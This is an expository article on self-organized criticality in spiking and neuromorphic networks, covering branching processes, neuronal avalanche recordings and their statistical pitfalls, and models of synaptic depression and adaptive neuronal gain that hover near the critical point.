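# Self-organized criticality through homeostatic plasticity in spiking and neuromorphic networks

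## Criticality, avalanches and plasticity

Self-organized criticality (SOC) is the process by which a system moves itself to the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour and stays there without outside adjustment. The idea comes from a 1987 physics model of sandpiles. Neuroscientists later applied it to the brain, where the boundary, or critical point, lies between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself or grows. Other researchers have tried to reproduce the process in simulated networks and in neuromorphic hardware, meaning circuits or materials whose physics produces dynamics like those of neurons and synapses. This work raises the questions of whether a network can bring itself to a critical state and what it would mean if a machine did.

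The review *The concrit framework* proposes critical brain dynamics as a mechanism that could unify competing theories of consciousness. According to *From structure to experience*, the cortex stays near the critical point in conscious states and moves away from it in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia.

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating evidence for one of three claims as evidence for another. The claims are that a network's activity has the statistics of a critical system, that the network is critical, and that it tuned itself to criticality. A network can show these statistics without being critical, and it can be critical because an engineer tuned it.

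### Neurons, synapses and phase transitions

A neuron sums the signals it receives from other neurons. If the sum crosses a threshold within a short window, the neuron fires a spike, a voltage pulse that *Time-dependent branching processes* puts at about 100 millivolts and one millisecond. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, that determines how much an arriving spike affects the receiving neuron. Excitatory neurons push their targets towards the threshold and inhibitory neurons push them away from it. Models usually have 80 per cent excitatory and 20 per cent inhibitory neurons, according to Zeraati, Priesemann and Levina (2020) in *Self-organization toward criticality by synaptic plasticity*. A typical model has a few hundred or a few thousand neurons, whereas the human brain has some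 80 billion, each with thousands of connections.

A phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of many units as some quantity passes a particular value. For example, iron's magnetization shrinks as the temperature rises and reaches zero at a specific temperature. Temperature is the control parameter here, and magnetization is the order parameter, the quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. In a spiking network, the control parameter can be the mean synaptic strength. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, use the probability that a cascade of spikes never ends as the order parameter. They also warn that neuroscientists use "criticality" for other transitions, such as those between order and chaos or between oscillating and non-oscillating activity, and that nobody has properly justified using the terms interchangeably.

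### The branching process

The standard model of a spreading cascade is the branching process. Each spike triggers some random number of spikes in the next time step, and the average of that number is the branching ratio, m. Starting from 64 spikes, the expected number at each later step is:

| m | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
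| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 96 | 144 | 216 | 324 | 486 | 729 |

A network with m below 1 is subcritical, one with m above 1 is supercritical, and m = 1 is the critical point.

Individual cascades vary widely at m = 1, even though the average in that row stays constant. Suppose each spike has an even chance of triggering two spikes or none. Half of all cascades then end with the first spike, about 14 per cent are still going after ten steps, and just under 2 per cent after a hundred. Because the average must stay at one spike per starting spike, the few cascades that reach step 100 average more than fifty spikes at that step. If the odds are changed so that m = 1.5, each cascade in an infinite network has a two-thirds chance of never ending. The chance is 18 per cent at m = 1.1 and zero at m = 1 or below. The order parameter therefore rises from zero with a kink but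 no jump, and physicists call such a transition continuous, or second-order.

The exponents of the critical state follow from the same arithmetic. The chance of surviving for T steps falls roughly as 1/T, so the probability of ending at exactly step T falls as the slope of that curve:

P(T) ~ T^(−2)

A cascade that lasts T steps contains a number of spikes per step that grows in proportion to T, so its total size s grows as T². Lasting longer than T therefore means exceeding a size of about T², and the chance of exceeding size s falls as 1/√s. The probability of a particular size is again the slope:

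P(s) ~ s^(−3/2)

These are power laws. A cascade ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, whether the comparison is between 10 and 100 spikes or between 10,000 and 100,000, so cascades have no typical size. In a subcritical network, large cascades become exponentially rare. At m = 0.5, a cascade started by one spike contains two spikes on average, including the first.

The two exponents are not independent. Write α for the size exponent, β for the duration exponent and γ for the exponent with which average size grows with duration. The reasoning above then gives

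(β − 1) / (α − 1) = γ

and for the branching process (2 − 1) / (3/2 − 1) = 2, which matches the growth of size as T². Physicists call this the scaling relation, or the crackling-noise relation.

Models that differ in detail can share the same exponents, and physicists group such models into universality classes. Carvalho, Fontenele and colleagues (2021), in *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, place the branching process in the mean-field directed percolation class, which usually includes contagion-like models on random or fully connected networks. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) likewise derives the exponent 3/2 in the mean-field limit, where each unit in effect responds to the average of all the others. Critical systems in other classes would have different exponents, so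 a measured value other than 3/2 does not by itself rule out criticality.

### The sandpile and its conserved grains

The branching process does not explain why m should equal 1. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld found a system that reaches its critical point on its own. In their sandpile model, grains drop one at a time onto a grid. A square that holds four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains leave only over the edge. When the pile is low, topplings stop early and grains accumulate. When it is steep, avalanches carry more grains over the edge than arrive. The pile settles where, on average, grains leave as fast as they arrive, and its avalanches then come in all sizes up to the size of the grid.

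This depends on a separation of timescales and on conservation. The next grain is added only after all toppling has stopped. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) lists slow driving and fast relaxation among the requirements of SOC. A toppling square loses four grains and its neighbours gain four in total, so activity inside the pile is neither lost nor multiplied as it spreads.

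Zeraati and colleagues compare the height of sand on a square to a neuron's membrane potential. The analogy is close, but spikes and summed potentials obey no conservation law. A spike may reach thousands of synapses and, depending on their weights, trigger many further spikes or none, while charge leaks from the receiving neurons and inhibition subtracts from it. At the critical point, each spike causes one more on average, so the network conserves spikes on average. A neural network has to adjust its synapses to reach this balance, which the sandpile gets from its toppling rule. Without conservation, a network may only hover around the critical point, which theorists call self-organized quasicriticality (SOqC).

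### Avalanches in slices of rat cortex

Dunkelmann and Radons proposed in 1994 that neural networks might organize themselves to a critical state. Beggs and Plenz reported the first neuronal avalanches in *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003). They grew seven slices of rat cortex on arrays of 60 electrodes and recorded 70 hours of spontaneous activity. They measured the local field potential, the pooled voltage of many neurons around each electrode, and counted each sharp negative peak beyond a threshold as an event. They then divided time into bins and defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of bins containing events, with an empty bin at either end.

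With bins of about 4 milliseconds, which matched the average interval between events, avalanche sizes followed a power law with exponent 3/2. The distribution of durations began with a slope near 2. The branching ratio, the average number of electrodes that one active electrode activated in the next bin, was 1.04. It fell to 0.7 when Beggs and Plenz randomly shifted the event times by up to 4 milliseconds, so it reflected the order of events. They also gave three cultures picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition. The power law disappeared, and avalanches either stayed very small or included every electrode. The power law returned after the drug washed out.

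The drug experiment is the most persuasive part, because it changes something close to a control parameter and the statistics change in the expected direction. The evidence for self-organization is weaker. The cultures reached this state without outside instruction, but the experiment did not track them as they approached it or identify what caused the change.

### Tests of criticality

The oldest test for criticality is to fit a power law to avalanche sizes. A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence, since other distributions also look straight over a short range. Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, therefore used likelihood to compare the power law with exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions, and the power law fitted clearly better. However, *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble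 Recordings*, a study of cats, monkeys and people, did not confirm a power law under stricter statistics. The size distributions of its field-potential avalanches looked straight on logarithmic axes, but so did those of avalanches built from positive voltage peaks, which are less closely related to neurons firing. Avalanches of spikes never clearly followed a power law. Even a good fit does not establish criticality, because non-critical systems can also produce power laws.

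The scaling relation is a stricter test than power laws alone, because three separately measured exponents have to agree. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen called it "the only true signature of criticality" so far, since random noise can also produce simple power laws. Sipling and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the relation holds in any scale-invariant system, critical or not. The derivation given earlier supports them, because it requires only that sizes and durations follow power laws and that size grows as a power of duration, not that the system has a phase transition.

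Another test of criticality is whether the power law's cutoff increases with system size. It should do so in a finite critical system, where only the system's size limits the power law, whereas the cutoff in a subcritical network stays the same. Beggs and Plenz analysed halves and quarters of their array and found that the cutoff followed the number of electrodes. However, using fewer electrodes shrinks the observation window without changing the tissue, and as *Scale-Invariant Neuronal Avalanche Dynamics and the Cut-Off in Size Distributions* notes, the window always limits the largest measurable event. The test is much better in simulations, where researchers can enlarge the network itself.

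The branching ratio m directly measures distance from the critical point, which a power-law fit does not. It also sets the autocorrelation time, which describes how long the network's activity stays correlated with its past and equals −Δt / ln m for time steps of length Δt. With 2-millisecond steps, m = 0.9 gives 19 milliseconds, m = 0.98 gives 99 milliseconds and m = 0.999 gives 2 seconds. This lengthening near the critical point is called critical slowing down, and it can be measured without defining an avalanche.

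Susceptibility is the size of the response to a small perturbation. In a subcritical branching process, one added spike produces 1/(1 − m) spikes in total, itself included: 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 1,000 at m = 0.999. Testing susceptibility requires an intervention, or at least a measurement of how strongly activity fluctuates. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* describes a related approach, borrowed from thermodynamics, that fits statistical models to recorded activity and looks for a diverging specific heat. However, Wilting and Priesemann regard the connection between this kind of criticality and avalanche criticality as an open problem.

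All of these measures are more informative when the experimenter varies the control parameter than at a single setting. Around a true critical point, autocorrelation time and susceptibility should peak at the value where the power laws appear, and the power laws should give way to exponential decay on the subcritical side. The field has not yet settled what would count as definitive evidence, which *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026) lists as an unresolved question.

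### How recording and analysis distort the tests

In theory, an avalanche is a causal chain of events, but in recordings it is defined as the activity between two empty time bins. A living brain is rarely silent, so the boundaries between avalanches depend on the bin width. Wide bins merge separate avalanches and flatten the power law, while narrow bins split single avalanches and steepen it. Signals such as the field potential also need a voltage threshold to define events, and changing that threshold can change the distribution again.

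Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann (2019), in *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches*, measured this bias in a model whose branching ratio they had set. The model had 160,000 neurons, each connected to about 1,000 neighbours, and 64 virtual electrodes. When each electrode recorded the spikes of a single neuron, only the critical network produced a power law. When each electrode averaged over its surroundings, as a field-potential electrode does, networks with autocorrelation times of 19 milliseconds, 98 milliseconds and 1.6 seconds all produced nearly the same power law, with exponent 3/2. Neighbouring electrodes picked up the same neurons, which created correlations that were not in the network. Electrode spacing affected the results more than the dynamics did. With 4-millisecond bins, the activity looked supercritical at a spacing of 100 micrometres,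 critical at 250 and subcritical at 500. The 2003 result rests on field potentials recorded at a spacing of 200 micrometres, so it may be subject to the same bias. This does not refute the result, since other groups have found power laws in the spikes of cultured neurons, but it makes the exponent 3/2 alone much weaker evidence of criticality.

Spike recordings have a different weakness, subsampling, because they capture only a few hundred neurons out of millions. Carvalho and colleagues simulated a critical network of 100,000 neurons, with true exponents of 3/2 for size, 2 for duration and 2 for growth, and analysed 100 of the neurons as if they were experimental data. The apparent exponents became 1.65, 1.87 and 1.34, close to the 1.54, 1.73 and 1.30 that they measured in anaesthetized rats. The apparent exponents from the model still satisfied the scaling relation, as (1.87 − 1) / (1.65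 − 1) is 1.34. The relation failed when they sampled roughly a tenth of the neurons with 1-millisecond bins, even though the model was exactly critical. It held again, with the true exponents, only when the sample approached the whole network. A recorded network can therefore fail this test and still be critical. The model matched the rat data only within about 3 per cent of its critical point, which supports criticality in those animals.

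Subsampling can also bias the apparent distance from criticality. *From Neuronal Spikes to Avalanches* (2021) reports that keeping a random 50 or 10 per cent of the spikes from a simulated branching process made it look further from critical than it was. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015) found that analysing random subsets in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons changed both the slope and the cutoff of the distributions.

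One remedy, from Wilting and Priesemann, avoids avalanches and instead estimates m from how quickly correlations in the ongoing activity decay as the time lag grows. Recording fewer neurons weakens the correlations at every lag by the same factor but doesn't change their rate of decay. In spike recordings from living animals, the method gave values between 0.94 and 0.998, a slightly subcritical range they call the reverberating regime because input echoes through the network for some time before it fades. The estimate assumes that activity spreads roughly as a branching process does. Simulations, and chips that log every spike, avoid the subsampling problem, but their designers still have to choose a bin width.

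### Families of plasticity

A network can reach m = 1 by itself only if some internal process changes the strength of its connections in response to its activity. Biological networks have several such processes, which Zeraati and colleagues classify mainly by speed.

Short-term synaptic depression is the fastest of these mechanisms. Each spike uses up part of the synapse's store of transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across, and the synapse stays weaker until the store refills, typically within hundreds to thousands of milliseconds. A large avalanche therefore weakens the connections that carried it, and another large one cannot occur until they recover.

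Hebbian plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that fire at nearly the same time. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), the change also depends on firing order, so a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weaker if it fires shortly after. Repeated pairings produce lasting changes. Hebbian plasticity is the main candidate for the biological mechanism of learning, but it tends to reinforce itself, because a stronger synapse makes joint firing more likely. Some models of this kind therefore need a further mechanism to keep the network near the critical point.

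Homeostatic plasticity is slow negative feedback that holds a neuron near a target firing rate. If a neuron loses part of its input, for instance after an injury, its incoming excitatory synapses strengthen over hours or days until the old rate returns. If it fires too much, they weaken. This joint change in a neuron's incoming synapses is called synaptic scaling. Other homeostatic mechanisms alter the neuron's excitability instead. Rewiring goes further by creating and removing synapses, and so changes which neurons can influence each other.

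Zeraati and colleagues suggest switching a plasticity rule off as a practical test of what it has achieved. If a slow rule has brought the synapses to their critical strength, the network remains critical after the rule stops. With short-term depression, the coupling keeps swinging around the critical value, so freezing it at any given moment will almost certainly leave a large network off the critical point. Many rules fall between these extremes.

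These plasticity rules respond to local quantities, such as a synapse's remaining transmitter, the interval between two spikes or a neuron's own firing rate. They do not act directly on the branching ratio m, which is a property of the whole network. Whether keeping a local quantity steady also brings m to 1 depends on the wiring, the external input and the rule's hyperparameters, which are constants such as a recovery time or a target rate that the designer sets in an artificial network.

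## Mathematical models of short-term synaptic depression

Short-term synaptic depression is an obvious candidate for holding a network near its critical point, because large avalanches weaken the synapses that carry them. The best-known model of this kind dates from 2007. In the preprint of that work, *Dynamical Synapses Causing Self-Organized Criticality in Neural Networks*, Levina, Herrmann and Geisel (2018) claim that a large network with such synapses becomes critical over a wide range of settings. Other physicists soon studied the same equations and concluded that it does not become critical. The disagreement turned out to depend on what one averages, and it led to most of the later theory of self-organization by depression.

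### The Levina-Herrmann-Geisel model

The model has N neurons, each connected to all the others. Neuron i has a membrane potential h_i between 0 and a threshold of 1. The potential does not leak away, so it stays put until some input raises it. At each time step, an external input picks one neuron at random and raises its potential by a small amount, I_ext (0.025 in the simulations with 300 neurons). A neuron that reaches the threshold fires, and its potential drops by 1. Physicists call this an integrate-and-fire neuron. When neuron j fires, the potential of every other neuron i rises:

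h_i → h_i + u·J_ij / N

J_ij is the synapse's store of transmitter, and u is the fraction of the store that one spike uses up. The store changes according to

dJ_ij/dt = (α/u − J_ij) / τ_J − u·J_ij·δ(t − t_j)

The first term on the right describes recovery, in which the store refills towards a maximum of α/u, more slowly as it fills. τ_J sets how long this takes. The second term describes depression, in which the store loses a fraction u of its contents each time neuron j fires. The pulse δ is zero except at these firing times, t_j.

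The product uJ is the effective coupling, the total amount that one spike adds to the potentials of the network. For a fully rested neuron, it equals α. With u = 0.2 and α = 1.4, a rested neuron's first spike adds 1.4, a second immediately after adds 1.12, and a third adds 0.90. Because the neuron loses exactly 1 each time it fires, a spike raises the network's total potential if uJ is above 1 and lowers it if uJ is below 1.

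An avalanche starts when external input makes a neuron fire and ends when no more neurons reach the threshold. The external input pauses during the avalanche, as in the sandpile model.

If the coupling is fixed at α₀, the model reduces to the branching process described earlier. The potentials spread out evenly between 0 and 1, so an increase of α₀/N pushes any given neuron over the threshold with probability α₀/N. Each spike reaches N neurons and therefore triggers α₀ more spikes on average. This makes α₀ the branching ratio m, so an infinite network is critical at α₀ = 1.

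Synaptic depression turns coupling strength from a fixed parameter into a variable with negative feedback. Strong coupling produces large avalanches, so each neuron fires more often and its synapses have less time to recover. Weak coupling has the opposite effect.

Levina and colleagues tested the feedback by varying α. With 300 neurons, avalanches were subcritical for α below 1.3, close to a power law near 1.4 and supercritical above 1.6, where many of them spread through the whole network. In networks of 500, 700 and 1,000 neurons, the range of α that gave a good power law grew with network size and was much wider than the range that worked with fixed synapses.

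### The mean-field argument

The simulations show a widening range but not where it ends, so Levina and colleagues calculated two averages that determine each other: the synaptic strength just before a spike, ⟨J⟩, and the interval between consecutive spikes of the same neuron, Δ.

Synapses that rest longer are stronger. If a neuron fires at regular intervals of Δ, the store must regain between spikes exactly what each spike removes, which gives

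u⟨J⟩ = α·(1 − e^(−Δ/τ_J)) / (1 − (1 − u)·e^(−Δ/τ_J))

For very long intervals this approaches α, and for very short ones it approaches zero.

The other relation works in the opposite direction, because stronger synapses make neurons fire sooner. It amounts to a budget for one neuron. Over one interval, the neuron must gain the 1 that it loses when it fires. Each of the other N − 1 neurons fires once in that time on average and contributes u⟨J⟩/N. The external input contributes I_ext·Δ/N. Therefore

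u⟨J⟩·(N − 1)/N + I_ext·Δ/N = 1

Levina and colleagues let the external input shrink as the network grows. Its share of the budget then goes to zero, (N − 1)/N goes to 1, and u⟨J⟩ has to go to 1 as well. The value of α drops out. It only determines how often the neurons fire, since for α above 1 the two relations together give

Δ = τ_J·ln[(α − 1 + u) / (α − 1)]

With u = 0.2, the average interval between a neuron's spikes is 1.10 τ_J at α = 1.1, 0.41 τ_J at α = 1.4 and 0.18 τ_J at α = 2. Raising α from 1.1 to 2 makes the neurons fire about six times as often but leaves the average coupling at 1. Below α = 1, the average coupling cannot reach 1 because even rested synapses are too weak. Levina and colleagues concluded that an infinite network of this kind is critical for any α of at least 1.

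This conclusion also depends on treating a network with fluctuating synapses as if every synapse had the average strength. A simulation of 100 neurons supports this step, since fixed synapses set to the average strength gave the same exponent, and the same deviation from a power law, as depressing ones. After a disturbance to all the synapses, the average strength returned to its old value within a few spikes.

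The results also held in random networks where each neuron was connected to only some of the others, once the synapses were rescaled. Small-world networks, which combine local connections with a few long-range ones, gave even cleaner power laws. Levina and colleagues also tried neurons whose potential leaks away, as it does in real cells. Power laws persisted for leak time constants up to about 40 milliseconds, but this version included a constant current, matched to the leak, that kept neurons close to the threshold. With strong leakage, the size exponent moved from about 3/2 towards 2.

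### The objection from conservation

Bonachela, de Franciscis and colleagues (2010), in *Self-organization without conservation*, reject the claim that the model is critical for every α of at least 1. Physicists had once described models of forest fires and earthquakes as self-organized critical too, but later work showed that they are not truly scale-invariant. Unlike the sandpile, these models have no conserved quantity. A slow process, such as trees growing back, loads the system, and avalanches dissipate what has built up. Loading pushes the system into its active phase, and dissipation pushes it out. The system can stay exactly at the critical point only if the parameters are tuned so that the two cancel. Otherwise it keeps swinging between the two phases, which Bonachela and Muñoz had named self-organized quasicriticality. In the Levina-Herrmann-Geisel model, synaptic recovery is the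 loading, and any spike that adds less than 1 to the rest of the network dissipates potential.

Bonachela and colleagues then simulated the model with u = 0.2, τ_J = 10N and up to 3,000 neurons. They first measured where the critical point lies when the synapses are fixed. In a finite network it is slightly below 1, at a coupling of 0.92 for 300 neurons and 0.95 for 1,000. They then switched depression on and followed the coupling averaged over the whole network. With 1,000 neurons, they found three kinds of behaviour:

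| α | Average coupling over time | Avalanche sizes | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Always below 0.95 | Power law with an exponential cutoff | Subcritical |
| 1.4 | Highest values just reach 0.95 | Power law whose cutoff grows with the network | Critical |
| 1.9 | Repeatedly rises above 0.95 and falls back | Power law with a bump at large sizes | Supercritical |

Small avalanches had an exponent close to 3/2 in all three regimes, so one could not distinguish the regimes from a recording that captured only small avalanches. The regimes differ in the cutoff and the bump, and the cutoff grew with network size only at α = 1.4 ± 0.1. This value was the same for every network size tested.

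Even at α = 1.4, the coupling is below its critical value most of the time and reaches it only at its peaks. Bonachela and colleagues found that the spread of coupling values does not narrow as the network grows. In a sandpile-like system, it should narrow until only the critical value is left.

They also identified the step in the mean-field argument that fails. The mean-field calculation would be exact if the synapses that come into play as an avalanche spreads had random strengths, each independent of the one before. The avalanche would then be a branching process in a random environment, whose behaviour depends only on the average strength. In the simulations, however, the strengths were strongly correlated. The coupling climbed over several small avalanches until it passed 1, and a large avalanche then brought it down again. A mixture of subcritical and supercritical avalanches does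 not have the same size distribution as a steady sequence of critical ones, even if the average coupling is the same. At α = 4, the average coupling just before a spike was very close to 1 for all the network sizes tested, yet the distributions had a pronounced bump that did not disappear in larger networks.

Bonachela and colleagues agree that the average branching ratio equals 1 over a broad range of α in the limit of a large network, but they dispute that this makes the network critical. The balance of potential in each neuron supports their objection. If the potentials neither drain away nor accumulate and the external input is negligible, each spike must on average replace the potential that it used, whatever the avalanches look like. *Can dynamical synapses produce true self-organized criticality?* (Costa, Copelli and Kinouchi, 2014) makes a similar point about data. The ratio of the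 number of neurons firing in each step to the number in the step before averages 1 even in a supercritical network, because sustained activity cannot grow forever.

Even without fine tuning, the model produces approximate power laws over a much wider range of settings than a network with fixed synapses. Bonachela and colleagues found that, in networks of more than 700 neurons, any α between 1 and 1.4 gave size distributions compatible with the 2003 recordings of Beggs and Plenz, although the simulated networks were subcritical. This makes the model a reasonable explanation of those recordings, but it also makes them weaker evidence that the tissue was critical.

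### Why the coupling hovers

A simpler rule shows where the swings come from. Kinouchi, Pazzini and Copelli (2020), in *Mechanisms of self-organized quasicriticality in neuronal networks models*, a review of the field, reduce depression and recovery to

W[t+1] = W[t] + 1/τ − u·ρ[t]

Here W is the average coupling and ρ is the fraction of neurons that fire in a time step. Every synapse gains 1/τ in each step and loses a fixed amount u whenever its sending neuron fires. In the Levina-Herrmann-Geisel model, the gain and the loss both depend on the synapse's current strength, but the feedback works the same way.

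The coupling stops changing when gain and loss are equal:

1/τ = u·ρ*, so ρ* = 1/(τu)

With τ = 1,000 steps and u = 0.1, ρ* is 0.01, so 1 per cent of the neurons fire in each step in the steady state. If a step lasts a millisecond, each neuron fires about ten times per second.

This steady state must lie slightly above the critical point, because without external input, activity can sustain itself only when W exceeds the critical coupling W_c, as in the branching process. If the network were exactly critical, ρ would fall to zero, nothing would offset the recovery term, and W would rise until there was enough sustained activity to balance recovery.

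How far above depends on the neurons. In the fully connected networks of Brochini, Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and self-organized criticality in networks of stochastic spiking neurons*, the sustained activity just above the transition is

ρ = (W − W_c) / W

Setting ρ to 0.01 gives W = W_c/0.99, about 1 per cent too strong. With a recovery time τ of 10,000 the excess shrinks to 0.1 per cent, and with τ = 100 it grows to 11 per cent. Only an infinite recovery time would remove it. Kinouchi and co-authors consider recovery times between 100 and 10,000 milliseconds biologically plausible, so a network following this rule should end up slightly supercritical.

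The calculation also assumes an infinitely large network, in which random fluctuations average out. In a finite network, fluctuations remain, and the feedback responds to them with a delay. While there is little activity, W rises by 0.001 per step, or 0.1 over a hundred steps. Activity grows very slowly just after W passes W_c, because each spike triggers only slightly more than one other, so W has overshot by the time a large avalanche develops. If every neuron then fires once, W drops by 0.1 almost at once and begins to climb slowly again, which produces a sawtooth pattern over time.

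Kinouchi, Brochini and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic oscillations produce dragon king avalanches in self-organized quasi-critical systems*, calculated how quickly such oscillations decay in an undisturbed network. They used a rule of the Levina-Herrmann-Geisel form, where A is the resting coupling strength, scaled so that the critical value is 1. With A = 1.05 and u = 0.1, a small deviation from the steady state spirals inwards, shrinking by about 1 per cent per step at τ = 100 but only 0.1 per cent per step at τ = 1,000. Their frequency formula gives a period of roughly 890 steps at τ = 1,000, so an oscillation loses only a little more than half its amplitude per cycle, and the random timing of spikes in a finite network is enough to sustain it.

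A longer recovery time therefore brings the steady state closer to the critical point and weakens the damping that would hold the network there.

### Adaptive neuronal gains

Simulating synapses takes a lot of computation because each one needs its own equation, and a fully connected network of N neurons has N(N − 1) synapses. The largest network that Bonachela and colleagues studied had almost 9 million. Brochini and colleagues moved the adaptation from the synapses into the neurons, which reduces the number of equations to N.

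Their neurons fire at random, with a probability that increases with the membrane potential. The gain, Γ, describes how steeply it increases. A network in which neurons respond twice as strongly to their input is equivalent to one with synapses twice as strong, so the critical point depends on the product of gain and coupling. If the potential does not carry over from one step to the next, the critical point is at ΓW = 1, and a network can reach it by adjusting either factor. Brochini and colleagues kept the synapses fixed and changed the gains:

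Γ_i[t+1] = Γ_i[t] + (A − Γ_i[t]) / τ − u·Γ_i[t]·X_i[t]

X_i is 1 if neuron i fires in that step and 0 otherwise. A spike lowers the neuron's own gain by the fraction u, and the gain then recovers towards A. Similarly, real neurons are known to fire less readily after they have been active, which Brochini and colleagues attribute to changes in the axon initial segment, where spikes start.

In simulations, the average gain moved close to its critical value from several starting points. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with exponent 3/2, but larger networks also showed a bump of very large avalanches. This is consistent with the calculation, in which the gain settles slightly above the critical value. For A = 1.1 and u = 1, it settles 0.01 per cent above at τ = 1,000 and 0.1 per cent above at τ = 100. Brochini and colleagues call this self-organized supercriticality. They speculate that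 it could help explain why people are prone to epilepsy, which would correspond to gains that drop too little or recover too fast, but they offer no data on this.

The rule still has three hyperparameters: A, u and τ. Costa, Brochini and Kinouchi (2017), in *Self-Organized Supercriticality and Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons*, reduced them to one. In their version the gain grows by a fraction 1/τ in each step, and a spike removes almost all of it. The average gain then settles at

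Γ* = Γ_c / (1 − 2/τ)

which is 0.2 per cent above the critical value at τ = 1,000 and 2 per cent above it at τ = 100. With so few equations, they could simulate 160,000 neurons. They had designed the model to produce avalanches and did not expect the oscillations that appeared alongside them, at frequencies they describe as compatible with known brain rhythms. A match in frequency is weak evidence, since the period depends on the recovery time that the modeller chooses.

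### Dragon king avalanches

A "dragon king" is an event too large to fit the power law that describes smaller events, and the name suggests that it has a separate cause. In these models, ordinary avalanches occur while the coupling or gain is near its critical value, whereas dragon kings occur when it swings to a peak, where the network is clearly supercritical and a large share of the neurons fire nearly together.

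The 2018 study by Kinouchi and colleagues shows how the two kinds of event mix in a network of 100,000 neurons with the one-parameter gain rule. At a recovery time of τ = 100, the avalanche size distribution had a clear bump at very large sizes. As τ increased, the distribution came closer to a power law with exponent 3/2. At τ = 5,000 the network looked subcritical, which they attribute to its finite size. The same network can thus appear supercritical, critical or subcritical, depending on its recovery time relative to its size.

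The ordinary sandpile has no such swings, so experiments could use them to distinguish the two theories. Kinouchi and colleagues point to bursts involving almost every neuron, recorded by other groups in cultured networks, but these bursts could have other causes. A network with fixed synapses that are slightly too strong would also produce very large avalanches, and so would tissue with blocked inhibition, as the picrotoxin experiment of Beggs and Plenz showed. A better test would measure synaptic strength or excitability between large bursts. If depression causes the bursts, the strength should climb steadily before each one and drop sharply after it.

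### Hovering in larger networks

According to Bonachela and colleagues, a defining feature of quasicriticality is that the swings persist in large networks. Later studies differ on whether the swings persist.

Costa, Copelli and Kinouchi argued in 2014 that a small change to the model removes the fluctuations around the critical point. They replaced the fully connected network with one in which each neuron excites 10 others at random, and they slowed synaptic recovery in proportion to the total number of synapses. The average branching ratio then approached 1, and its spread shrank as N^(−1/4), which is a factor of less than three between 500 and 32,000 neurons. With 30,000 neurons, the branching ratio was 1.000, with a spread of 0.012.

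Their avalanches did not fully support their claim that this was true self-organized criticality. To get size distributions that depended correctly on network size, they had to set the recovery constant to a particular value and scale it with N^(1/3). The mean coupling organized itself, but the avalanche statistics needed tuning, as Bonachela and colleagues had found in the original model.

The branching ratio is also an unreliable indicator of criticality in networks of this type. According to the 2020 review, Campos and colleagues found that depression creates correlations between synapses, so networks with fixed wiring are critical at an average branching ratio of about 1.1 rather than 1. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of synaptic strengths does equal 1 at the critical point. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the most strongly amplified pattern of activity grows in one step.

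Costa, Brochini and Kinouchi reported in 2017 that the fluctuations do not vanish in large networks if the recovery time stays finite. A year later, Kinouchi and Brochini concluded the opposite from larger simulations, with 4,000 to 1,024,000 neurons and recovery times between 320 and 2,000 steps. For each recovery time, the fluctuations kept their size up to a certain number of neurons, which was higher for longer recovery times, and then began to shrink. Random noise weakens as a network grows, while the damping depends only on τ, so the damping prevails in a large enough network.

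This could reconcile the results. In the Levina-Herrmann-Geisel model, τ_J is proportional to N, so a larger network has weaker fluctuations but also weaker damping, and the swings can survive at any size. Bonachela and colleagues also tried fixed recovery times and saw no significant difference, but their networks of at most 3,000 neurons may have been too small to show the decline.

This reconciliation is incomplete. Kinouchi and colleagues ran these simulations on a simplified model in which a spike weakens randomly chosen synapses instead of the ones that transmitted it, which removes the correlations between synapses. The reconciliation also conflicts with the 2014 result, where the fluctuations shrank even though recovery slowed in proportion to N.

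A recovery time that grows with the network is hard to justify biologically, because a synapse has no access to the number of neurons in the brain. However, a large network with a fixed τ settles slightly above the critical point, while if τ grows with N, the average moves to the critical point and the swings may continue. Neither choice has yet produced a network with depressing synapses that both settles at its critical point and generates critical avalanches without tuning. Kinouchi and colleagues add that real neurons receive noise from outside the network, which does not weaken as the network grows and would keep the swings going in either case.

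Their 2020 review accepts quasicriticality as the expected outcome and treats it as good enough to explain recorded avalanches. As a rough guide, it recommends a resting strength A between 1 and 2 times the critical value, any u between 0 and 1, and a recovery time above 1,000 steps. A later section discusses whether choosing such ranges still counts as tuning. Peng and Beggs tried to remove the need to choose u by adding a second, slower rule that adjusts it after each avalanche. According to the review, u then reaches a suitable value by itself, but the rule relies on the fraction of neurons at the edge of the network that fired, which a single synapse could not detect.

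### Depression without a continuous transition

Depression can also produce the usual signs of criticality near a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, where activity jumps from nearly nothing to a high level instead of rising smoothly from zero. The review describes a model by Millman and colleagues in which leaky neurons with depressing synapses switch between a quiet state and an active one. In the active state, the branching ratio was close to 1, and avalanche sizes and durations had exponents of 3/2 and 2, respectively.

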